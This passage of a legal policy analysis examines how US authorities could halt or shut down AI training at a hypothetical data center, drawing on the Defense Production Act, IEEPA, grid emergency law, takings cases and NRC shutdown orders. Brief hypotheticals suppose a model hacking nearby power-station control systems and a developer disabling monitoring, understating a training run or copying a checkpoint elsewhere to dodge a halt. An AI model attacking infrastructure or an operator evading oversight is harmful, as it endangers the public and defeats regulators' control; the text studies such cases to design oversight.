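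The government has used the allocations power restrictively at least once. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency relied on it to keep certain masks and gloves from leaving the country without its approval, although the purpose was still to relieve a shortage at home. This contradicts the Institute for Law & AI's statement that no administration has used the power since the end of the Cold War. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let the Act's original power to requisition property outright expire in 1953.

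As of early December 2026, the Act is in force, but most of it will expire within days unless Congress acts. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress has since revived and extended it for short periods. Trump signed the latest extension on September 2, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). It moved the expiry date in the U.S. Code from September 30 to December 11. A House bill would extend the Act for five years. The annual spending bills face the same deadline, and lawmakers had not agreed on them when Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* (2026) appeared.

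A lapse would prevent agencies from issuing new priority-rated contracts, although they could arguably still place rated orders under some existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few sections that have no expiry date. One of them, section 708, lets the President approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defense against antitrust suits. Developers could use such an agreement to pause training together without fear of prosecution for colluding. The agreement would not bind companies that stayed out, so it can't replace a halt order, but section 708 is probably the part of the Act best suited to a slowdown.

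### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

A President who wants to stop a transaction with a foreign party usually turns to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. He must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. He can then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national, and freeze property in which a foreign party has an interest. In a 2024 memorandum, the Institute for Law & AI cites a count in which IEEPA was the sole or main statute for 65 of the 71 emergencies since 1976.

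This power works quickly when the target is foreign. If a sanctioned foreign company rented part of the East cluster, the Treasury could freeze its dealings with the operator overnight, and any hearing would come later. The power fits the North cluster much less well, because an American developer is training a model there on American soil and the feared danger may come from the model itself. The government could look for a foreign investor, engineer or customer, but the weaker that connection, the more the order would look like disguised domestic regulation.

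The statute also exempts personal communications and "informational materials", and courts have enforced those exemptions against a President. In August 2020 Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and the Commerce Department prepared to ban downloads and then most of the services that kept the app running. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions before they took full effect, largely because the app carried the kinds of material Congress had exempted. A developer serving a chatbot to the public could make a similar argument about the South cluster. It is less certain whether model weights count as informational material, a question the Institute for Law & AI treats as open.

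The Biden administration's 2023 order used IEEPA more modestly, as the basis for a proposed rule that would have required cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report training runs that could support malicious cyber activity. The government would have learned of some dangerous work, but the rule would not have stopped it. The Commerce Department can also use a different statute to impose a license requirement on a single company immediately, by sending it an export-control letter. In 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, which is a reason not to read the law's general verbs too broadly.

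### Turning off the electricity

Tarn Valley draws about 200 megawatts, and its chips stop without power. Texas has gone furthest toward making it possible to interrupt power to such sites. Its Senate Bill 6, which Governor Abbott signed in June 2025, generally applies to customers that draw 75 megawatts or more. If such a customer connects after 2025, its utility must have a protocol, and any necessary equipment, to curtail the site's supply when the grid operator orders involuntary cuts. The grid operator can also tell large customers with backup generators to use them or reduce demand when power is short.

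If Tarn Valley were a new site in Texas, the equipment to cut its power would already be in place. The legal trigger would not help an AI regulator, because the law allows curtailment only to protect the grid, and power must be restored when the shortage ends. An official who invented a shortage to stop a model would risk a lawsuit for acting on a pretext. Cutting the power would also stop the whole site, unless it could shed load one cluster at a time. If the operator had enough diesel generators, the training run might continue anyway.

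Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order temporary connections and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity, with or without notice or a hearing. The Secretary can use this power during a war or an emergency arising from a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes". The permitted orders do not include disconnecting a customer, so the Secretary would have to argue that an order to deliver power elsewhere implied an order to stop delivering it to Tarn Valley.

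The Department of Energy has used this section often, almost always to keep power flowing. In May 2025 it ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open days before its planned closure, and it has renewed the order repeatedly. Orders that conflict with environmental rules can last up to 90 days at a time. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department authorized the Texas grid operator to call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites. That order applied directly to data centers, but the department's aim was to free electricity for other customers while the computers kept running.

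Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, best fits an AI emergency that threatens the electric grid. The President must first identify a "grid security emergency" in writing. This can be an actual or imminent physical attack, a solar storm, an electromagnetic pulse, or a malicious act by electronic communication that threatens essential parts of the grid. The Secretary of Energy can then order whatever emergency measures he judges necessary to protect or restore the grid's reliability, again without a hearing. The order can bind the owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure. It expires after fifteen days unless the President issues a new determination.

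If the model on the South cluster began breaking into the control systems of nearby power stations, the government could argue that Tarn Valley was a user of the infrastructure under attack and that disconnecting the cluster was a necessary measure. The developer might answer that "malicious" requires a person with bad intentions, and that nobody had told the model to do it. A court would have no precedent, since no President appears to have declared a grid security emergency. Section 215A would not apply if the model were instead helping someone design a pathogen.

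## 1951 to 2026: who pays when the government stops a business

A lawful halt can still cost someone a great deal of money. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". Lawyers call an action that creates this duty to pay a "taking". An owner with a large claim usually sues in a specialized trial court, now the Court of Federal Claims, and can appeal to the Federal Circuit. An owner who wins receives money, but the judgment does not restart the business.

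### A coal mine and a gold mine

On May 1, 1943, with miners threatening a national strike, President Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of the Interior to take possession of the coal mines. Mine officials had to agree to work as the government's agents, fly the American flag and post signs reading "United States Property!" The Pewee Coal Company said that the government held its mine until October 12. The mine lost $36,128.96 in that period. The trial court attributed $2,241.26 of that loss to government operation, mainly because wages rose after a federal labor board's decision.

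In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court let Pewee keep its $2,241.26 award. Justice Black reasoned that a government that takes over a business becomes its proprietor, so it collects the profits and bears the losses, even if Pewee might have lost more by running the mine itself. The government would ordinarily owe the reasonable value of using the business, much like rent, but Pewee had not claimed that. Only three other justices joined Black's opinion.

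The government had treated gold mines differently the previous autumn. Order L-208 of October 8, 1942, gave nonessential gold mines seven days to stop breaking new ore and sixty days to stop everything except maintenance. It exempted small mines and let owners claim exceptional hardship by letter. Officials hoped the miners and their equipment would move to mines producing copper and other metals needed for the war. The order lasted until June 30, 1945.

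The owners sued, but the U.S. Supreme Court denied them compensation in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Justice Burton wrote that the government had neither occupied nor used the mines, and that the owners' losses were incidental to a reasonable wartime regulation. He rejected the trial court's view that the order was arbitrary, and added in a footnote (reproduced on FindLaw) that the usual remedy for arbitrary government action is an injunction, not compensation.

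Justice Harlan dissented, pointing out that the government wanted the mines idle and had got everything it wanted from them. In his view, the owners' right to payment should not depend on whether officials took the "ceremonial step of planting the American flag". His objection applies well to AI, because the whole purpose of a halt order is to idle a cluster.

The majority's distinction still gives an agency reason to be careful about how it acts at Tarn Valley. If it orders the North cluster to stop and then leaves, it is in roughly the same position as the officials who closed the gold mines. If it takes over the control room and uses the chips for its own safety tests, it is more like the government when it ran Pewee's mine. An order to hand over the model's weights would raise a separate problem, because the Supreme Court held in a 1984 case about Monsanto's trade secrets that forced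 disclosure could be a taking, though not where the company had submitted its data knowing the conditions.

### Temporary bans and short-lived chips

When the government restricts property without occupying it, courts generally weigh three factors from *Penn Central* (1978), in which New York City had refused to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The Federal Circuit's *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994) lists them as the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and its interference with "reasonable investment-backed expectations".

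For a thirty-day halt of the North cluster, the first factor would probably favor the agency if it acted to prevent serious harm to others. The second would depend on how much of the cluster's total value the developer and operator lost, and thirty days is under two percent of a five-year hardware life. The third would depend partly on timing. A company that bought its chips in late 2026, when several halt bills were already before Congress, would find it harder to claim surprise than one that bought them in 2022.

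The main case on temporary bans is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A planning agency had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to protect the water. Landowners argued that a total ban was automatically a taking for as long as it lasted. The Supreme Court refused to consider those months in isolation, since the land would regain its value when the ban ended, and said such claims should be judged under the *Penn Central* factors. Justice Stevens worried that paying for every delay would make ordinary planning too expensive or push officials into hasty decisions. He also thought a ban of more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

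Lakeside land is a poor comparison for chips, which have a short useful life. A lot left empty for 32 months is still there afterwards, but the same delay would use up more than half of a five-year hardware life. A developer could therefore argue that a computing halt becomes a taking much sooner than a building ban does. No court appears to have decided that question, and the agency would probably win if the halt lasted only a few weeks.

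### Banks that knew the rules

Owners of seized banks have done badly in claims for compensation, even though the government physically took over their premises. In 1989 federal regulators appointed a conservator, an official manager, for Saratoga Savings and Loan in California, and the conservator took possession of its offices the next day. Within seven months the government had liquidated most of Saratoga's assets and liabilities. Its owner claimed that the seizure was a physical taking, as in *Pewee*.

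The Federal Circuit's *California Housing Securities Inc v. United States* (1992) rejected the claim. Saratoga had chosen to enter a closely regulated business and had accepted federal deposit insurance, the government's guarantee of customers' savings. It knew that regulators could seize an institution that lost substantial assets through unsafe practices, so it had no right to keep them out when that happened. Pewee, by contrast, could expect payment because the seizure scheme "appeared suddenly", after the company had gone into coal mining.

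Golden Pacific National Bank failed much faster. In June 1985 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, made a surprise inspection after a tip. The bank had been selling "yellow" certificates of deposit, which it treated as investments outside its own books. The Comptroller decided they were ordinary deposits, which the bank needed assets to cover, and began drafting an order to stop the practice. Rumors of the investigation then started a run on the bank, and he declared it insolvent before he could issue the order.

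The owners insisted that the bank was solvent. They first sued for damages, but the suit failed because the government is immune from such claims when officials make certain discretionary judgments. Their takings claim also failed, because they could not reasonably have expected the government not to enforce the banking laws. Even a company that disputes the facts of its closure can therefore receive no compensation from either type of claim.

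These cases give Congress a reason to write a halt power into a license before a site opens, because an operator that accepts the condition will struggle to claim compensation when the agency uses it. Tarn Valley is already running without a license, so a new halt power would be as sudden for its owners as the coal seizures were for Pewee. That would help their claim for compensation but might not be enough, since the gold-mine order was also sudden and the mine owners still lost.

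Another difference is that Saratoga got deposit insurance in exchange, while a computing license might only let a company keep doing what it was already doing. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a physical taking of raisins, the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that could cancel the growers' right to payment. A data-center operator would surely cite that case if an agency seized its equipment.

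The East cluster's forty tenants might have the weakest claims, even though they would not hold the license or have agreed to its terms. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steelmaker's output, and a buyer with a valuable contract for some of that steel recovered nothing. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it.

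### Payment and immunity in the emergency statutes

Congress can pay more than the Constitution requires. *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606*, which contains the wartime communications power, requires the President to calculate just compensation for "such use or control" and certify the amount to Congress (subsection (e)). An owner who thinks the amount is too low receives 75 percent of it and can sue for more. If the President certified $20 million for the use of Tarn Valley's fiber links and the operator disputed the amount, it could collect $15 million once Congress appropriated the money and seek the rest of its claim in court.

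Subsection (e) probably doesn't cover closure, the case that matters most here. The subsections that grant the power list "closing" a station separately from its "use or control" by the government, and subsection (e) mentions only the second. An operator whose links the President closed would have to seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment, where *Central Eureka* would count against it.

Two other statutes also provide payment for use. The U.S. Code (2015) lets the government take possession of a licensed power project when national safety demands it, but requires "just and fair compensation for the use of said property". The Atomic Energy Act's compensation section, in the U.S. Code (2010), has the same 75 percent formula as the communications law. Neither statute has a ready-made rule for a site that the government only wants switched off.

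Section 707 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. § 4557) protects companies that obey a government order from liability for damages and penalties resulting "directly or indirectly" from compliance, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The law firm Haynes Boone reads this as protection against claims by commercial customers whose orders a company delays or displaces. Like section 708 on voluntary agreements, section 707 has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service.

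Lawyers disagree about how far the immunity extends. *Defending the Producers*, an article on compelled manufacturing, argues that it should also cover claims over defective products. At Tarn Valley, the immunity would shield the operator from the developer's claims but would not replace the operator's lost rent, which the developer might still owe under its contract.

A new halt law would need its own immunity clause. General contract law often excuses a company that cannot perform because of a government order, but the parties can agree otherwise. The night staff at Tarn Valley should not have to check forty contracts for such terms before they switch anything off.

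### What a stopped day costs

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. At $50 billion per gigawatt, a 200-megawatt site would cost $10 billion, with $7 billion for the chips and related equipment and $3 billion for everything else. Tarn Valley's older chips would have cost somewhat less. In 2025, Amazon cut the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, so five years is a reasonable estimate of the hardware's life.

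The other inputs are assumptions: fifteen years for the building and remaining equipment, $70 per megawatt-hour for power the operator must pay for even if unused, and the earlier rent of two dollars per chip per hour. The North cluster has two-thirds of the site's chips, and its costs below are two-thirds of the total.

| Cost per idle day | North cluster | Whole site |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chips and related equipment | $2.6 million | $3.8 million |
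| Building and other equipment | $0.4 million | $0.5 million |
| Power | $0.2 million | $0.3 million |
| Lost rent | $4.8 million | $7.2 million |

Adding all four lines together would double-count, because the rent normally pays for the other three. Compensation for a thirty-day halt of the North cluster would be about $95 million if the law reimbursed only the wasted equipment and power, and $144 million if it reimbursed the rent.

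The developer could also lose sales. If its new model would have earned $10 million a day after launch, a thirty-day delay could cost up to $300 million, although some customers would buy later. Courts generally leave such consequential losses out of just compensation, so a drafter who wanted to cover them would have to say so.

### Four ways to share the loss

The simplest design is for the government to pay no compensation, which is close to what the gold-mine and bank cases already allow. This costs taxpayers nothing and lets an agency act without first finding money. The loss then falls on whichever company must bear it under the contracts, even if that is a small developer that could not survive it.

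Congress could instead promise payment for unfounded orders, but it would have to define "unfounded." Suppose an agency has good evidence of a one-in-ten chance that a training run will cause a catastrophe. Stopping the run for a month is sensible, even though nine times out of ten the feared danger will turn out not to exist. A law that judged the order by hindsight would require payment in those nine cases, at an average cost of $130 million per halt. Chicago's poultry inspectors faced this kind of rule in 1906, when they were liable if a jury later found the meat sound. A better rule would require payment only if the agency lacked adequate grounds when it acted, and would refuse payment to a developer that hid relevant test results.

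An industry fund would spread the cost among the companies whose work creates the risk. If covered sites ran five million chips constantly, a levy of one cent per chip-hour would raise $438 million a year, enough to cover the rent for three thirty-day halts of a cluster like North. The fund could pay innocent tenants within weeks, without waiting for a court to decide whether the order was justified. Developers would object to paying for a competitor's mistakes, though the levy would be only half a percent of the assumed rent.

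Private insurance would let each company choose its own protection. If the North cluster had a one percent chance each year of a thirty-day halt, its expected annual loss would be $1.44 million, and an insurer would charge more than that. The insurer might also insist on safety audits. But ordinary business-interruption policies usually pay only when there is physical damage, which is why most American businesses that sued their insurers over COVID-19 closures lost. Insurers would have to write new policies with almost no history on which to base prices, and one newly discovered danger could stop many insured sites on the same day.

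### Timid officials and careless ones

The best argument against payment is that an official whose order might cost the government $144 million will wait for better evidence, and in an emergency waiting may be the worst choice. The Comptroller faced a bank run in 1985, and depositors would not have benefited if he had stopped to estimate what the shareholders might claim.

The opposite worry is that officials will order too many halts if the government never has to pay compensation. L-208 offers some support for this worry. The government later estimated its potential liability at $30 million to $60 million, and the number of gold miners who transferred to other mines was, in Burton's words, "disappointingly small". If officials had expected to pay compensation, they might have asked beforehand how many miners would move. But the Court found that they had considered the matter carefully,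 so L-208 is weak evidence that they were careless.

Both arguments assume that the agency itself pays, but a permanent Treasury fund, not the responsible agency's budget, covers most court judgments against the United States. A payment rule might therefore compensate companies without changing officials' behavior much.

A mixed design looks best. An industry fund would pay tenants who had nothing to do with the danger, whether or not the order was sound. The developer and operator would receive payment only if the agency lacked adequate grounds when it acted, and part of that money would come from the agency's own budget. The agency's share should have a fairly low cap, because a $144 million charge for one mistake could leave a small regulator unable to pay its inspectors.

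## 1954 to 2026: immediately effective orders to nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants in the United States and can order one to shut down before any hearing. This is probably the existing American power closest to what a licensing law for Tarn Valley would need. It depends on the danger of the licensed activity itself, whereas the emergency powers over radio, industry and electricity depend on a war, a shortage or a failing grid. In 2001, officials drafted a shutdown order under this power but never issued it.

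### Section 161 and the officials who sign

The power comes from section 161 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which lets the Commission, a body of up to five members, issue the orders it considers necessary to govern licensed activities, "to protect health and to minimize danger to life or property". Congress did not list the dangers. In a 1990 draft rule, the NRC's lawyers read the few court decisions on the section as recognizing a uniquely broad and flexible authority. The Commission's secretary returned the draft with comments (Chilk, 1990, *SECY-89-321*). The lawyers also relied on cases about the FCC, whose general powers have similar wording. That comparison offers weaker support since a court read the FCC's general powers narrowly in a 2005 ruling on television receivers.

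Section 2.202, the regulation that governs these orders, has let them take effect immediately since 1962, when the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, regulated nuclear plants. The NRC also relies on section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets an agency skip the usual warning to a licensee (NRC, 2015). Since 1991, the NRC has been able to serve orders on unlicensed people within its jurisdiction, such as a plant's employees. A computing law would need to allow orders to unlicensed parties too if the operator of Tarn Valley held the license and the developer did not.

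The regulation used to name the officials who could sign orders: the directors of several staff offices and, in emergencies only, the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official. The 1990 draft gave the power to the Commission and let it delegate internally, so that the regulation would not need amending whenever an official's title changed. The current text refers only to "the Commission", so a plant manager has to consult the delegations to find out whether a particular director may sign. Those delegations may also be changing. Nuclear News' *NRC reorganization update* (2026) reported in April that the agency would create an Office of Advanced Reactors and an Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector, but whether either will take over the authority to sign shutdown orders is unverified.

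### What the order must contain

eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders* gives the text in force in July 2026. An order must describe the violations, or the "potentially hazardous conditions or other facts", that justify it, and specify what the NRC proposes to do. The NRC can therefore act against a plant that has broken no rule. The order must also state the issues for a hearing and the date it takes effect.

Unless the order sets a different deadline, the recipient has 20 days to file a written answer under oath that admits or denies each charge. The recipient can also demand a hearing within that period. Anyone else the order may harm can do the same if they meet the NRC's ordinary requirements for joining a case.

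Ordinarily, the recipient can contest an order before it takes effect. The NRC can make an order take effect immediately if it finds that the public health, safety or interest requires this. It can also do so when nothing dangerous is happening, if it finds that the violation or the conduct behind it was willful. In either case, it must give its reasons.

When the NRC revised the rule, two industry bodies, the Nuclear Energy Institute and STARS Alliance, asked it to remove willfulness as a separate ground. The NRC declined. Probably the best defense of that ground appears elsewhere in the same document, where the NRC said that its whole program depends on licensees acting with integrity and reporting candidly. A developer at Tarn Valley that deliberately understated the size of its training run might be doing nothing dangerous, but the agency would no longer have reason to trust its other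 reports.

### How the developer could fight the order

Suppose a computing agency had the same procedure and ordered the North cluster to stop on day 41. The developer could file a motion to set aside the order's immediate effectiveness, with or before its answer to the order. The motion would have to give specific reasons and include sworn statements or other evidence. It would go to a presiding officer, which at the NRC is a licensing board or an administrative law judge.

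The agency's staff would have five days to respond. The regulation requires a decision "expeditiously" but sets no deadline. NRC's *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* (1990), the proposal that led to this procedure, anticipated a ruling within fifteen days of the motion's referral. Fifteen days would cost the developer $72 million at the $4.8 million a day assumed earlier.

The presiding officer could not stay the order in the meantime. If the developer lost, the ruling would be the agency's final decision on immediate effectiveness, so the developer could challenge it in court. If the developer won, the cluster would have to stay off until the Commission itself decided the matter, and the regulation sets no deadline for that decision. The two industry bodies wanted a winning licensee to be able to restart unless the staff obtained a stay. The NRC said such changes were beyond the scope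 of its rulemaking.

This default makes sense for a reactor if a mistaken restart could be far worse than losing a few weeks of electricity. It is harder to defend once the agency's own judge has found the evidence for a halt inadequate. A computing law could keep the cluster off for five days after such a ruling, then let the order lapse unless the agency's leadership renewed it.

Only a person to whom the NRC issued the order can file the motion challenging its immediate effect. Under the same rule, if an agency served an AI facility's operator alone, the developer and the tenants could request a hearing on the order but could not file that motion. The hearing on the merits might also be delayed, because the staff can ask to postpone it for good cause. The 1990 proposal gave a criminal investigation as an example.

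### More than suspicion, less than proof

The presiding officer upholds the order if adequate evidence supports both its grounds and the need for immediate effect, and sets it aside if it is based only on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".

In 1990, the NRC compared the test to probable cause, the standard police must meet to make an arrest. The staff needs reasonably trustworthy information that would lead a person of reasonable caution to believe that the charge is true or that the action is necessary for safety. A sworn statement from a knowledgeable official can be enough, even if the official did not witness the events. Under the proposal, the presiding officer would not weigh the staff's evidence against the licensee's and would draw every inference in the staff's favor.

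In 2005, a licensing board described the test in somewhat stricter language. The staff had to show, with "reliable, probative, and substantial" evidence, that the licensee had violated a requirement and that the violation was willful or posed a risk requiring immediate action. The evidence did not have to make these claims more likely true than false. This wording fits a case about a violation better than one about a newly discovered hazard, for which section 2.202 requires no violation.

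An anonymous message saying that the developer at Tarn Valley had disabled its security monitoring would only be grounds for suspicion. If network records showed that the monitoring stopped sending data on the date given in the message, and an official who had examined the records swore to this, that would probably be adequate evidence. The developer might still prove at the full hearing that it had merely moved the monitoring to another server.

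The test is also useful for uncertain dangers. An agency that believes a training run has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe cannot show that a catastrophe is likely, but it only has to show adequate evidence that the risk exists and that stopping is necessary. The dispute would then be about how large a risk makes a stop necessary, and the NRC's test does not specify a threshold.

The NRC borrowed the test from cases about agencies suspending companies from bidding on government contracts. Courts had accepted it there when the government's interest was significant and the risk of a mistake was slight. The second condition matters for a drafter who copies the test for AI, because experts disagree about what a model can do and will sometimes be wrong.

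### David Geisen and the 2015 rule

On January 4, 2006, the NRC barred David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, from the nuclear industry for five years, effective immediately. It charged him with deliberately helping to give the NRC information that he knew was incomplete or inaccurate. A federal jury also convicted him of making false statements. But the judge had allowed the jury to convict him if he either knew the statements were false or deliberately avoided learning the truth, and the jury did not specify which it had found.

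The NRC's misconduct rule covered only actual knowledge, so the licensing board could not treat the conviction as settling the case. The board set aside the five-year ban in August 2009, after more than three and a half years. Geisen had never challenged the order's immediate effectiveness, so nobody had applied the adequate-evidence test to it.

One of the board's judges was concerned that section 2.202 could be read to place the burden of proof on the recipient, because it required the recipient to argue that the order was not based on adequate evidence. The NRC's 2015 amendment settled the point by separating two burdens. The recipient must start the challenge and offer some evidence that the order is unfounded (the burden of going forward). The staff must then convince the presiding officer that the evidence is adequate (the burden of persuasion).

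The amendment also confirmed that the presiding officer can hear live testimony, including cross-examination, if it would help with the decision. Either side can request this, and the staff can then respond through witnesses instead of in writing. The NRC did not expect live testimony to cause delay, and noted that the order would remain in effect even if it did.

The NRC said all this clarified existing practice, which is fair. The presiding officer still cannot order subpoenas or discovery (the process by which one side obtains the other's documents) for this purpose. The two industry bodies asked the NRC to give the recipient the NRC investigators' report and all the evidence, and to define "adequate evidence" more fully. The NRC declined both requests.

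The lack of discovery would matter less to an AI developer if the dispute concerned its own test results, since it would already have them. It would matter a great deal if the agency relied on an intelligence report that a foreign government had stolen the model, because the developer would have to offer evidence that the report was wrong without having read it.

### Five reactors and an arithmetic error

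The NRC has ordered reactors to shut down even when there was no visible danger. On March 13, 1979, it ordered five to shut down within 48 hours: Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and both units at Surry in Virginia. Engineers had discovered a flaw in a computer program that the plants' designer, Stone & Webster, had used to check whether pipes would survive an earthquake. No pipe had broken, and the accident at Three Mile Island didn't happen until two weeks later.

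An earthquake shakes a pipe in several directions at once. The program calculated the loads separately and then added them with their plus and minus signs, so loads in opposite directions could cancel. Loads of 10 and −8 became 2. In a real earthquake the two may not peak together, so engineers commonly combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 12.8. A pipe that the calculation showed to be strong enough might therefore have been too weak.

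The NRC halted the plants because the calculation it had relied on to license them was unsound. It did not know that any pipe would fail or that an earthquake was coming. The ground for the halt was narrow and checkable, and it made clear how the owners could restart. They had to repeat the analysis with an acceptable method and strengthen any supports that failed it. Maine Yankee restarted after about ten weeks, and other plants took until late summer.

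A similar case could arise with AI. Suppose a developer received permission for a training run after showing that earlier versions of its model failed a test of hacking skill, and an engineer then found that a bug in the scoring software had marked successful attacks as failures. Nobody would yet know whether the model was dangerous, but the safety case would no longer hold. An agency could order the run to stop until the developer had repeated the test.

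### Asleep at Peach Bottom

On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. One of the plant's two reactors was running and the other was already shut down for refueling. A week earlier, the agency had received a report that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. The NRC sent inspectors to watch the control room around the clock, interviewed people at the plant, and concluded that operators, including shift supervisors, had periodically slept or been inattentive for at least five months.

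The equipment worked, but the NRC objected that a reactor needs alert people to respond when something fails, and that the managers had tolerated the problem. The evidence was strong for a case that moved so fast, because it combined an initial report with interviews, and the agency could check within days whether the report was credible.

Ending the shutdown was much harder than ordering it. The company had to convince the NRC that it had changed how it managed the plant, and the first reactor did not restart until the spring of 1989. Demonstrating a better attitude has no clear end point, unlike repeating a pipe calculation. A halt at Tarn Valley for poor security or careless supervision could similarly drag on unless the order specified what the developer had to show, such as thirty consecutive nights of complete staffing records.

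### The order that nobody sent

In early 2001 inspectors found cracks running around several nozzles on the reactor lids at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. These nozzles are metal tubes through which the control rods enter the reactor. If a crack grew far enough, pressure could eject the nozzle and let cooling water escape. That August the NRC asked plant owners how they had inspected their nozzles and when they would inspect them again. It wanted the most susceptible plants to inspect by the end of the year.

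Davis-Besse was one of them. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order that would have closed the plant by December 31, 2001. FirstEnergy then offered to close it on February 16 and to take extra precautions until then, and the agency accepted and did not issue the order.

In March 2002, workers making repairs found that boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a cavity more than six inches deep through the steel of the lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the pressure there. The plant stayed closed for two years.

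The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that a wish to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy had largely driven the decision to wait. He also concluded that the agency seemed to have set an unreasonably high standard by requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, when it should have asked whether it still had reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed the criticism and defended the staff's judgment.

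The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined the decision in 2004. It found that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant. The staff had instead used guidance for judging proposed license changes, and had estimated the risk of waiting with a method the investigators considered flawed. The lack of guidance is at least as worrying as any sympathy for the owner, because a conscientious official would also have had to decide without it.

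Inspections at other plants from the same manufacturer had found cracked or leaking nozzles, and the agency understood how a crack could cause a serious accident. Davis-Besse's operator had not shown that its own nozzles were sound. A materials engineer could have put these facts in a sworn statement, and they would probably have supported an order under the 1990 explanation of adequate evidence. The legal test does not seem to have been the obstacle, since officials appear to have required more evidence than it did.

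The order would not have mentioned the cavity, because the staff did not know about it and were worried about cracks. An agency with partial evidence may stop the right plant for an incomplete reason. This supports acting when the agency is no longer assured that a plant is safe, but not acting on a hunch.

FirstEnergy had also given the NRC misleading information about its past inspections, which led to the case against Geisen. Boric acid deposits had prevented inspectors from seeing parts of the lid. If the company had said so plainly, the argument for immediate closure would have been much stronger. A regulator that gets most of its facts from licensees can easily receive the least alarming evidence about the worst plant. A computing regulator would face this problem from the start, because AI developers run many of the tests on their own models.

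### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. Section 2.202 has changed little so far. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025), a November 2025 rule removed some provisions on evidence and confidential information that the agency considered duplicative or inconsistent with statutes. Section 2.202 was not among them. The NRC amended the section in March 2026, when it introduced a new licensing framework called Part 53, and the section now refers to that framework. NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), in effect since May 15, concerns hearings on licenses.

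A larger proposal would impose strict deadlines on contested licensing cases. In *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), NRC expected enforcement cases to be "only minimally impacted". But the proposal would also stop company officers who are not lawyers from representing their companies, so the owner of a small company that receives an order might need to hire a lawyer before filing a motion. The agency planned to issue the final rule on October 20, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). It is unverified whether it did so, or whether the final rule kept that restriction. The same timeline puts a broader rule on reactor licensing and safety oversight in February 2027.

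The changes to inspection may matter more, because an order needs evidence and inspectors are one of the few sources of it that the licensee does not control. In March 2026 the Commission approved a leaner inspection program that, with other changes, cuts baseline inspection hours at reactors by 38 percent, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency cites long-term improvement in plant performance, which may justify fewer hours, but Davis-Besse also had a good reputation before 2002.

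### From the control room to the data hall

The NRC stations its own inspectors at the plants. The 2026 changes assume at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). These inspectors can look at the equipment, talk to the night shift and confirm that a shutdown has happened. To issue orders as fast as the NRC does, a computing agency would need people at Tarn Valley with access to the logs and enough expertise to understand them. Even then, they could still miss problems. Resident inspectors at Peach Bottom missed the sleeping operators for months, and those at Davis-Besse did not recognize what the acid deposits meant.

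Nuclear engineers also share limits on things they can measure, such as a leak in gallons per minute or the thickness of a steel wall, and the license can state which readings require a shutdown. AI researchers have no comparable limit for how capable a model may become, so a halt based on a model's abilities would lead to more disputes about whether the evidence is adequate than an order about a leaking pipe would.

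A computing cluster is physically easier to stop than a reactor, which needs cooling long after it shuts down. The North cluster could save a checkpoint and stop within minutes. But the developer could copy that checkpoint to another site the same night, whereas a reactor stays where it is.

The procedure for nuclear plants carries over to AI better than the measurements do. An agency could require a sworn answer, offer a quick challenge and put the burden of persuasion on its own staff without knowing exactly when a model becomes dangerous. It could also issue an order because a required assurance is missing, a ground that the NRC used in 1979 but left unused in 2001. If a safety test was due on day 40 and the developer at Tarn Valley asked to postpone it until the run ended on day 90, the agency could order a pause until the test was done. It would need to prove only that the test was due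 and that the developer had not completed it.

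## 1966 to 2026: cease-and-desist orders against banks

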